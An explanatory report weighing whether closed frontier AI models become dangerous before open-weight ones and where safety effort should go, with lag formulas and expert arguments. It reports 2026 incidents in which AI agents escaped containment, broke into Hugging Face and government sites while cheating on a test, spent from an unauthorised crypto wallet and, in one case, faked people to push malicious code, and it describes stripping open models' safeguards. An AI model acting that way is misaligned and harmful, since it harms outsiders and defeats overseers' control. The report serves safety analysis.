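# Will corporate frontier AI become dangerous well before open-source AI, and where should safety effort go?

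## What the claim says and what it assumes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest AI models on their own computers and let people use them through an app or a paid API. Other developers publish their models for anyone to download, run and change. Some people in the AI safety debate predict that the leading companies' closed models will become dangerous well before any downloadable model does. They therefore recommend that lawmakers and safety researchers focus on those companies first.

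The usual shorthand for this is "corporate AI" against "open-source AI". Both labels are loose enough to mislead.

### Frontier, open-weight and open-source models

A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

In policy writing, "frontier" has meant either models at the cutting edge or models above some fixed level of riskiness, a distinction Toner and Fist drew in their 2023 summary of a series of expert workshops. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early case for regulating the leading developers, defines a frontier model by risk, as a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Toner and Fist pointed out that a definition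 by risk will in time include models far behind the state of the art, because the risk threshold stays fixed while the cutting edge advances. Downloadable models may well end up dangerous but no longer at the cutting edge. This report therefore uses "closed frontier model" to mean one of the most capable models of its time, available only through its developer's own service.

Closed and open are the ends of a scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model, though staff may use it every day. The next three levels let people use the model in one app, let other companies' software call it, and let customers retrain it without holding the weights. At the fifth level, the model is open-weight, which means anyone can download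 its weights. At the last two levels, the developer also publishes the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without them.

Most of what people call open-source AI is only open-weight. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserved "open source" for projects that publish data and code as well as weights, such as EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo, which Lambert helped to build. Many open-weight licences also carry conditions that no open-source licence would. For example, firms that sell access to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, need a separate agreement if their revenue exceeds $20 million. These differences matter a good deal to scientists and businesses, but they matter less for danger, because people can run or alter a model without its training data and a licence is unlikely to stop a criminal.

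Downloading the weights changes who controls the model. Every request to a closed model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns, close an account or repair a fault for every user at once. It can also hold the model back, as Google did in September 2026 with its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

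The developer's safeguards do not work on a model that runs on somebody else's machine. The developer does not see the requests and cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Users can retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing, or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier for casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can still get a copy from someone who saved one. Theft could put a closed model in a similar position, except that the thief might keep the copy private. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025.

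### Companies on both sides

The word "corporate" doesn't distinguish closed models from open ones, because companies build most of the leading open-weight models too. Lambert's examples are Meta (Llama and Muse), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM). The French company Mistral appears in the same lecture's timeline from 2023. Some firms release both open and closed models. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 while keeping its strongest systems closed, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists Gemma, a family of open models, alongside the closed Gemini. The volunteers and non-profit institutes that "open source" brings to mind work mostly on fully open projects, and the forecast is not really about them.

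The relevant distinction is therefore how a developer releases a model, and the same company may release one model openly and keep the next closed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects even a simple split between open and closed, and it may be right to do so for writing rules. For the forecast, it is enough to ask whether outsiders can download the weights, because once they can, the developer can no longer take the model back.

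A rule aimed at "AI companies" would in principle cover Moonshot as much as OpenAI. In practice, some firms are more involved in safety policy than others. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published frontier safety policies. The list includes Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. People who recommend working on "the companies" generally mean the leading closed developers.

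### What counts as dangerous

Testing the forecast also requires a definition of "dangerous", and the companies' own safety policies contain a usable one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, levels of ability at which a model without protective measures "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". To set a level, Google's staff identify the main routes by which a model could lead to such harm, then the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them. For example, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Another level covers cyberattacks. Google tests its models against these levels and sets alarm points below them, so that a warning should come before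 a model reaches one.

A level of this sort is a danger threshold, meaning that a model at that level could contribute to severe harm unless new safeguards are in place. A closed model can pass the threshold and still do little damage because its provider has put filters and monitoring around it. Passing the same threshold can be more serious for an open-weight model, because the only safeguards are those its developer trained into it, which users may be able to remove, and whatever defences the rest of the world has built.

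Under its policy, Google also considers what other public models can already do when it judges whether a release is acceptable. Google reasons that if a model of similar ability is available with few safeguards, its own release probably adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and tools already allow. An open-weight model that crosses a capability threshold could therefore lead to looser precautions on closed models.

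Severe harm can come from misuse or from loss of control. Misuse is harm done by people who use a model for a bad purpose, such as a criminal who gets its help to attack a hospital's computers. Loss of control is harm done by a model acting against the intentions of those responsible for it. In the extreme scenario that Bengio and colleagues define, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Developers now assess misuse and loss of control separately. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) measures "malicious use" and "loss of control" as separate axes of risk, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) safety report gives each its own chapters.

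The distinction matters here because criminals cannot misuse a model that is unavailable outside the company, but a model that deceives its overseers could do damage while only the company's own researchers are using it. Google's framework reflects this. For misuse thresholds, Google requires safeguards on use only before it offers a model to outsiders. It also sets thresholds for models that speed up or automate AI research, and a lower one for models with enough stealth and awareness of their own situation that Google cannot rule out their undermining human control. For all of these models, Google also requires an assessment of high-risk use inside the company.

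### The lag

Call the date on which the first model of a given kind reaches a danger threshold the crossing. For any threshold T, the lag is then

L(T) = (date of the open-weight crossing of T) − (date of the closed crossing of T).

If a closed model first reached some level of hacking ability in March and an open-weight model reached it in December, L(T) is nine months. If an open-weight model reached it first, L(T) is negative and the forecast is wrong for that threshold.

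Each threshold has its own lag, and there is no reason to expect the lags to be equal. Open-weight developers might be close behind in hacking and far behind in biology, or the reverse. Most comparisons measure the lag on general tests of ability, and that lag need not match L(T) for any threshold that matters.

Nobody can know the exact lag until both a closed model and an open-weight model have crossed the threshold. Until then, the time since the closed model crossed is only a lower bound. For example, if a closed model crossed ten months ago and no open-weight model has yet, the lag is more than ten months.

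Outsiders can also underestimate the lag because companies have models internally before releasing them. Suppose a company has a model in March that can do something dangerous, releases it in June, and an open-weight model matches it in December. The lag was nine months, but outsiders will count six. The extra three months are part of the danger of loss of control, since the company was already using the model. They may not help with defence against misuse, because people can hardly prepare for an ability they do not know about.

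### The argument, step by step

With these terms the argument goes as follows.

1. Closed models cross danger thresholds before open-weight models do.
2. The lag is long enough to matter.
3. The first crossing is where most of the preventable harm lies.
4. Work on the leading companies also covers the later open-weight crossing, or leaves time to turn to it.
5. So regulation and safety work should go to those companies first.

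Step 1 is the forecast itself, and there is a good general reason to expect it. Toner and Fist argued that if AI development continues as it has, new abilities are likely to appear first in the models that take the most computing power to train. Those models will come from the biggest spenders, but they will be closed only as long as the spenders don't release the weights, which is a business decision they could change.

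Whether a lag is long enough to matter depends on what defenders have to do in that time. Nine months is plenty of time to update a web browser but very little to replace the control systems of a national water supply. Step 2 therefore depends on how the lag compares with the time it takes to build defences, and the forecast estimates only the lag.

The claim about preventable harm is plausible for loss of control, because the first model able to evade its overseers will probably be a closed one, and its developer will have no earlier case to learn from. Anderljung and colleagues gave a related reason for regulating frontier developers, that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed. The claim is less plausible for misuse. Until open-weight models also become dangerous, criminals have to go through a provider. The provider's safeguards may fail, and criminals can then do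 real harm, but once a dangerous model is open-weight, there may be no safeguards at all.

Step 4 could be right in two ways. The first is that work on closed models carries over to open ones. Some of it surely does. A good test for bioweapons ability can be run on any model, and understanding how an attack would unfold helps a hospital whichever model the attacker uses. Guardrails carry over badly. The essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, offers little or no defence once users can retrain the model themselves. Rules carry over only to the developers they cover. The second way is that time remains to change direction after closed models become dangerous, which again depends on how long the defences take.

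In the following invented case, the forecast is true but the recommendation is false. Suppose that on January 1, 2030, a closed model becomes able to help amateurs shut down hospital computer systems, and that an open-weight model gains the same ability nine months later, on October 1. The closed provider blocks nearly all such requests, so misuse of its model does 10 units of harm over those nine months. One extra safety team could prevent 5 of those units. From October on, misuse of the open-weight model does 10 units of harm a month until somebody secures the hospitals, which would take the same team 18 months.

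If the team goes to the company first and turns to the hospitals in October, it finishes there in April 2032. The closed model causes 5 units of harm and the open-weight model 180, for a total of 185. If the team starts with the hospitals in January 2030, it finishes there in July 2031, and the harm is 10 units from the closed model and 90 from the open-weight one, for a total of 100. Going to the company first is therefore worse by 85 units, even though the closed model became dangerous well before the open-weight one.

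In general, let S be the harm the team can prevent at the company, h the monthly harm from the open-weight model while defences are missing, and D the number of months the defences take. A team that stays at the company until the open-weight crossing does better than one that starts on the defences at once only if

S > h × min(L, D),

where L is the lag in months and min(L, D) is the smaller of the two numbers. In the invented case S is 5 and the right-hand side is 90.

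Either of two changes to the story would make the recommendation right. If securing the hospitals took six months instead of 18, the team could spend January to March at the company and still have the hospitals ready by October. The recommendation would also be right if the danger in the closed model were loss of control, with 400 units of harm at stake inside the company before October and half of it preventable. S would then be 200, and the team should go to the company first even though the hospitals would wait nine months longer.

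## The case for concentrating on the frontier companies

Focusing safety effort on the frontier companies first makes sense if much of the preventable harm would come from them, and most people who recommend this think it would. They worry more about a developer losing control of a very capable model than about criminals using chatbots, and they expect one of a handful of firms to have the first such model.

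### Power inside institutions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, said in 2024 that he wanted open models to trail the frontier by a year or two, so that people could study each new danger before everyone had access to it. Open models already trailed by about that much, so he expected "the main action" to stay with closed ones.

Ngo's larger fear was a power grab by AI systems working inside influential institutions. A model that escaped onto the internet would have to find money and computing power while people tried to shut it down, whereas one working inside a large company would already have passwords, a budget and staff who rely on its work. Ngo took rogue open models seriously, but he didn't think they would gain much power by spreading across the internet.

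Developers let their newest models work on their own code and research, so the most capable model in the world may also be one of the best placed to do damage. But an army or a bank can give an open-weight model just as much access. Ngo's fear supports the recommendation only if powerful institutions mostly choose the most capable models and those models are closed. That seems likely as long as the difference in ability is worth paying for.

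Ngo also thought it easy to be too scared of terrorists, and worried more about a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions of people. That worry fits the recommendation badly, because North Korea would have trouble opening an account with OpenAI but can download an open-weight model like anyone else. Ngo's expectation also depended on open models staying behind. If they looked like catching up, he wanted developers to give defenders access for a fixed period before releasing the weights.

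### Waiting for the first small disaster

By August 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, put the lag at only about six months in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), but he too thinks safety campaigners should put their effort elsewhere. He calls himself neutral on open-weight AI. He doubts that it can last, but he would rather wait and see what happens than spend political capital on a ban.

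On loss of control, he argues that nobody yet knows how to align AI, meaning how to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. People who tinker with open-weight models therefore aren't undoing a solution that the companies have already found. If the companies do find one, their aligned models will have about six months to warn of a dangerous open-weight model and prepare for it. He expects defenders to keep the advantage after that. He adds that people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it, because frontier training takes so much computing power.

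For misuse, he proposes campaigning for early action only against dangers where waiting for "the first foreshock" would be too late. He argues that voters resent the cost of preparing for a disaster but react strongly once it has begun, so campaigning early uses up a lot of goodwill.

Alexander thinks an AI takeover passes the test because a system clever enough to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, and because alignment research may take years. He thinks hacking fails the test because, although criminals with open-weight models might do billions of dollars of damage, governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism scares him more, but he expects a warning there too. The median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and he expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more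 effective, so an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person will kill two. He predicts that the government will then panic and ban everything.

Alexander raises the best objection himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between the twofold improvement and the thousandfold one. We can roughly estimate how likely that is. Going from 2 to 1,000 takes about nine doublings of an attacker's effectiveness, so the window for a warning lasts about nine times as long as one doubling. If attempts occur at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in a window of w years is e^(−rw).

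| Time for effectiveness to double | Length of window | Chance of no attempt, at one a year | Chance of no attempt, at three a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 36 months | 5% | about 0% |
| 2 months | 18 months | 22% | 1% |
| 1 month | 9 months | 47% | 11% |

The rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A warning is nearly certain if progress is slow, but may be only slightly more likely than not if progress is very fast. Alexander replies that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which moves us towards the last column and makes a warning much more likely. He also thinks the hacking alone would get people's attention.

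But an attempt during the window is a useful warning only if somebody establishes that AI helped and the government acts in time. If that takes six months and effectiveness doubles every two months, the attempt has to come in the first 12 months of the 18. At one attempt a year, the chance of getting no useful warning rises from 22% to 37%.

A ban also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. It can only stop later releases, so it works if the model behind the small disaster is much less dangerous than the models that would have followed. If ability jumps, the same downloaded model could cause both the small disaster and the large one. The median of zero deaths is not very reassuring either, because it would still be zero if one attempt in fifty killed a million people.

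His prediction about politics has since had a mild test. Alexander lists the Hugging Face incident, a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, beside 9/11 and COVID as a case where people reacted only after the event. Two months after the break-in, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that lawmakers and experts were pressing the companies to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for a slowdown. But President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". This doesn't refute Alexander, because a break-in that killed nobody is not much of a foreshock, but it suggests that the government may react more slowly than he expects.

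Alexander is more convincing when he argues that campaigning against the companies that support open-weight AI would use up all of the safety movement's goodwill and still fail. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, had just signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. A less provocative option is to limit the training of very large models, which would apply to Meta or Mistral as well as to OpenAI, even if the law didn't mention openness. But an open-weight model needs stricter limits than a closed model of the same ability, since its developer cannot add safeguards later. A common rule would therefore tend to be too weak for open-weight models or needlessly harsh on closed ones.

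### The dispute over *AI 2027*

If AI progress sped up sharply, a lag of some months might matter much more than it does today. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, depicts such a speedup, with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arriving within about three years. Nearly everything in the story happens in or around a leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. In *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…* (2025), Andrew Dickson objected that the scenario mentions open source only once, in passing, and Kokotajlo replied in the comments.

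Dickson assumed for the sake of argument that open models would stay a year behind. In the scenario, a model in February 2028 can plan the creation and release of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. With a one-year lag, almost anyone could have such a model by February 2029. Dickson similarly asked how a rogue AI could be terrifying in 2027 and harmless in 2028. OpenBrain's staff are seriously worried about losing control of their models in 2027. A year later, people could run equally capable models with no safeguards, and some would set them loose on purpose.

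Kokotajlo replied that in 2028 some minor developer might release a model as capable as OpenBrain's February 2027 one, though he was not sure that anyone would. But by then, he said, an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the armed forces. With access to intelligence data, they would probably find any terrorists building a bioweapon. They would also know how to stop mirror life, or at least how to protect people from it. He said a year is "so long that it means irrelevance" during an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research. He said more than once that he was not confident of this. When Dickson asked for supporting research, he answered that it depends on "takeoff speeds", or how quickly AI improves once it can do much of the research itself.

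It does depend on that, and the difference is easy to work out. Suppose that the best open-weight model today matches the closed model of L months ago. Let s(u) be the speed of progress at the closed frontier at time u, where 1 is the speed at the start of the period. The distance between the two models at time t, in months of progress at the starting speed, is

G = ∫ s(u) du, from u = t − L to u = t.

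If AI progresses at a steady speed, an open-weight model that lags the frontier by 12 months is 12 months of progress behind. If the speed instead doubles every quarter, going from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 over the year, the same 12-month lag amounts to 3 + 6 + 12 + 24 = 45 months of progress at the original speed. If the doubling continued for another year, a 12-month lag would amount to 720 months, or 60 years, of progress at the original speed.

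So on Kokotajlo's assumptions, a rogue open-weight model would be far too weak to beat the systems defending against it. If progress is slower, the defenders would be only modestly better than the rogue model, and Dickson's question would still need an answer. Ngo's point about position is part of the answer. OpenBrain's 2027 model is frightening partly because the company has given it the job of researching its own successors, and nobody would give the same model that job in 2028, when much better ones exist.

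Being outclassed matters less for a weapon, because a pathogen design is as deadly in 2029 as it was in 2028 unless somebody has built the detectors, drugs and protective equipment to deal with it. Even a superintelligent adviser would need factories to make these things and people to install them. For bioweapons, then, Kokotajlo's answer requires rapid progress in the physical world as well as in research. It also requires the superintelligent systems to be on our side. In the "race" ending of the scenario they are not, and open-weight models hardly matter because humanity has already lost to a closed one.

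Kokotajlo relies on a different argument for the years before the explosion. He thinks that open-weight models of 2025 to 2027 couldn't build a supervirus on their own and that few human groups would want their help to build one. He would be much more concerned if someone convinced him that, for example, ten groups would love to build such a virus and that a lack of expertise had stopped them. Whether such groups exist is a better question than most in the debate, because a historian of terrorism could at least try to answer it.

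Supporters of a slowdown should worry about Dickson's point that if the leading companies slow down, dangers that need less ability than superintelligence will have longer to spread before any superintelligent defence arrives. Similarly, under the formula, if the closed frontier stands still for the last six of the 12 months, the distance falls from 12 months of progress to six. Slowing the companies may well be right on other grounds, but it would reduce the head start that the companies-first argument depends on.

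Kokotajlo's argument also depends on the speed-up staying with the leaders. A reader of Dickson's post offered a recent counterexample. After the leading developers showed they could train models to "reason" through problems in steps, others copied the method within a few months, in some cases for less than $5,000. One such project raised a small model to frontier level in school mathematics, though the model stayed bad at everything else. Alexander's claim that people can use an open-weight model but not improve it is therefore too strong for narrow skills, and some dangerous skills may be narrow.

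### What closed models did in 2026

People who favour the companies-first approach can now cite real incidents instead of hypothetical scenarios. In 2026, closed models repeatedly did things their developers had neither authorised nor wanted, sometimes to outsiders who did not know they were part of an experiment.

The best-known case is the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking ability in July, with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but they got onto the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then into systems at Hugging Face, the site that hosts open models. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of this activity. Its agents were largely trying to cheat on the test,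 though the break-in did not improve their scores. They coordinated on an improvised message board, where 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

This attack is an excellent example of step 3 of the argument, that most of the preventable harm lies at the first crossing. The public did not have the model, so only better containment, monitoring or training inside the company could have stopped the attack.

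OpenAI has since published a list of misbehaving agents. Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that it contained 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an internal model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found and had no permission to use. Both models went ahead after questioning in their written reasoning whether they were acting ethically.

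In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. According to Condon, OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a separate escape on September 20 by another internal research model. A company in a tight race doesn't stop its most important project lightly, so the pauses are some evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously.

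The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, also had an incident in July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

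Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because UK AISI had switched off the developers' filters and left the internet connected on purpose, and some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible to complete legitimately.

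A follow-up study makes it harder to blame the set-up alone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary of the original run from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 attempts. They then ran the experiment on other models, and six of the seven they compared often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, the models said an attack would hurt real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, and the researchers suspect it behaved better partly because it more often noticed that someone might be testing its alignment.

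These incidents also complicate Alexander's test. He puts takeover among the dangers that give no warning, but models in 2026 gave plenty of warning by acting openly and often clumsily. OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Alexander could reply that a much cleverer model would not be so clumsy, and he might be right. But the case for acting early on takeover now depends more on how long alignment research takes than on a lack of warning.

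### First to be dangerous, or first to be watched?

All of the incidents above involve closed models. Before taking that as support for the forecast, we should ask how we would know if an open-weight model had done the same. The public hears of an incident only if it happens, somebody notices it, and somebody who has noticed decides to publish. In rough terms,

reported incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share published.

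Closed models could lead in reports because they lead in actual incidents or because the other two factors are larger for them.

Noticing a model's break-ins takes a lot of work. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it found three break-ins by its own models after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a fourth, from January, which turned up in August in transcripts that Anthropic had overlooked. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. OpenAI was also slow. According to Forlini, it added four cases from June to its list in October, and had learned of three of them only in August or September. A hobbyist or criminal who runs an open-weight model at home is unlikely to search the logs at all.

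Developers also differ in how much they publish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, collected 44 cases for its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of the 24 it drew from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking developers by these numbers would therefore mostly measure how open they are about incidents.

Even these two companies don't publish everything. In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German coding wiki and made more than 15,000 edits to it. Engadget reported in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that OpenAI had already known for weeks. OpenAI said it had kept quiet because the case was similar to others it had shared, and that the industry needed standards for reporting such incidents. Days later, researchers traced the agents to at least 12 more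 websites (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026).

So a lack of reports about open-weight models is weak evidence that they are behaving well. It still counts for something, because victims can also detect attacks. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. If open-weight agents were causing break-ins on that scale every month, at least some of the victims would probably have reported them. But a victim may not be able to tell that an open-weight agent was responsible. OpenAI used its own records to connect the Hugging Face attack to its models on July 20.

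The abilities of closed models support the forecast. The agents in the Hugging Face incident found and combined previously unknown security flaws, and they had that ability regardless of how many other incidents went unreported. In September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new closed model, Astra, was the first it had placed at "Critical", its own danger threshold for hacking. A model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

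That makes the companies a real source of danger now, and it justifies a good deal of safety work inside them. But counting incidents can't settle whether they became dangerous well before open-weight developers did. That would require giving both kinds of model the same tests. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios that could test for one part of the danger, the tendency to attack outsiders, but the seven models whose words and actions they compared all came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

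The worst behaviour in the incidents came from models running with their safeguards reduced or switched off. Closed models run that way only under special arrangements for testers and staff, but anyone with an open-weight model can routinely run it that way. OpenAI expects many other models, "including open-source ones", to reach comparable capabilities soon.

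## The case for treating open-weight models as urgent in their own right

If open-weight models soon match the hacking abilities of OpenAI's best model, the forecast will still have been right, because a closed model got there first. But some researchers and campaigners think the open-weight models could do more harm. A company can restrict, monitor and withdraw a closed model, but nobody can do that with a model that criminals have already downloaded. On this view, the order in which models become dangerous is a poor guide to where safety work is needed.

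### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

People who download a model can remove its safeguards. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model seemed to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) better than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI added that users who run such a model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust these are. Many users don't even have to remove the safeguards themselves, because, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face already hosts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models, with every guardrail deliberately removed.

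An open-weight release is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

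Mistakes do more harm when a release is permanent. A faulty closed model does harm until its provider notices and fixes it, while a faulty open-weight model does harm until somebody builds defences against it. If the fix takes two weeks and the defences take 18 months, the harm lasts about 36 times as long. To keep the expected harm equal, the open-weight developer would have to be 36 times less likely to have misjudged its model. The full difference applies only to the first open-weight model with a given dangerous ability, because a second adds much less harm once criminals have the first.

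Releasing a model's weights lets more people use AI without supervision. It doesn't necessarily give far more people access to AI, since the popular closed chatbots already have enormous numbers of users. Someone OpenAI has banned can use a downloaded model, and so can someone who would never type a certain question into a service that keeps records. The largest models need expensive machines, but people can rent those.

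Finally, the lag may be too short to prepare in. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported UK government tests showing that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. A country that starts preparing only after a closed model has shown that an attack is possible has about half a year to finish.

### Defences that assume the weights are secret

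Early in 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay about the dangers of the next few years and how to meet them. Andrew Dickson loved the essay but thought it had a major omission. In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* he points out that Amodei never mentions open models in nearly 20,000 words, and argues that nearly all of Amodei's defences assume that bad actors do not have the model weights.

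Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests, runs a separate classifier that blocks answers about bioweapons, and can close the accounts of people who misuse the service. None of these safeguards work on a model running on somebody else's computer. Amodei is especially worried about disturbed individuals who want to kill many people but lack the skill. Account controls are best at keeping those people out, but anyone can download an open-weight model anonymously.

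Dickson argues that the same goes for loss of control, since Anthropic's precautions cover only its own models. He is also sceptical of Amodei's proposal to deny advanced chips to China. He says authoritarian governments are already building surveillance systems with open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi.

Dickson is right about defences built into or around the model, but other defences don't depend on the model. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous one whichever model the customer used, and a vaccine works regardless of who designed the virus. So Dickson goes too far when he writes that the only proposals are forms of global surveillance. He dislikes that option and doubts that any country could introduce it in time. He adds that Kokotajlo's superintelligent defenders can't help yet because they don't exist, while the bioweapon risk "is already here in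 an early form".

He does not want a ban either. He calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods, does not support regulating open-source AI today, and wants people to spend the remaining time looking for alternatives. He therefore argues for building defences sooner, and only indirectly for restricting releases. Amodei has since partly addressed the gap. Semafor quotes him as writing that open models "potentially present a higher risk", although he wants developers to test all powerful models for safety, open or not.

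Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He reasons that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and judged it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. As Papadatos argues, the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest, because a somewhat weaker model that helps everyone can do more damage than a stronger one that refuses to help criminals.

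More recently, Whitehead (2026) similarly reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in tests of how models behave as agents, carrying out tasks on their own. Such tests measure a model as its developer released it, which is the best case for an open-weight model because users can make it less safe.

Papadatos objects to publishing dangerous abilities, not to publishing weights as such. A developer could satisfy him by keeping a model closed or by publishing one that lacks the dangerous ability. Most people who value open models would much prefer the second option, so it matters a good deal whether developers can build such a model.

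### Leaving hazardous material out of training

The simplest method is to leave the dangerous subject out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without biology that could help with weapons. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8 to 9% of the documents. A milder version used a small AI model to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did as well on unrelated subjects as those trained on ordinary data.

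The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material removed from their training data, as an attacker might. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack needs only about $50 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their safeguard is modest in absolute terms and suggest that the real obstacle is finding good text to retrain on. The dataset they used, a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge, and its tests together cost more than $200,000 to make. A dangerous version might be even harder for a would-be bioterrorist to put together.

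That obstacle disappears if the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which are trained on protein sequences instead of text. Scientists use these models in biotechnology, and developers typically publish the weights. When the team left viral proteins out of the training data, larger models lost more of their performance on those proteins, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. But retraining the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, on the missing sequences restored its performance on viral proteins and cost between $47 and $79.

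The filter also worked unevenly. Most of the loss in the model's ability to predict the effects of mutations was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The model was almost as good as before on the influenza family, which a safeguard against pandemics should cover.

Encouragingly, the cost of undoing the filter rose with the size of the model. If it kept rising in proportion, undoing it on a trillion-parameter model would cost about $20,000, enough to deter a casual attacker but not a ransomware gang. This is a long extrapolation from a different kind of model.

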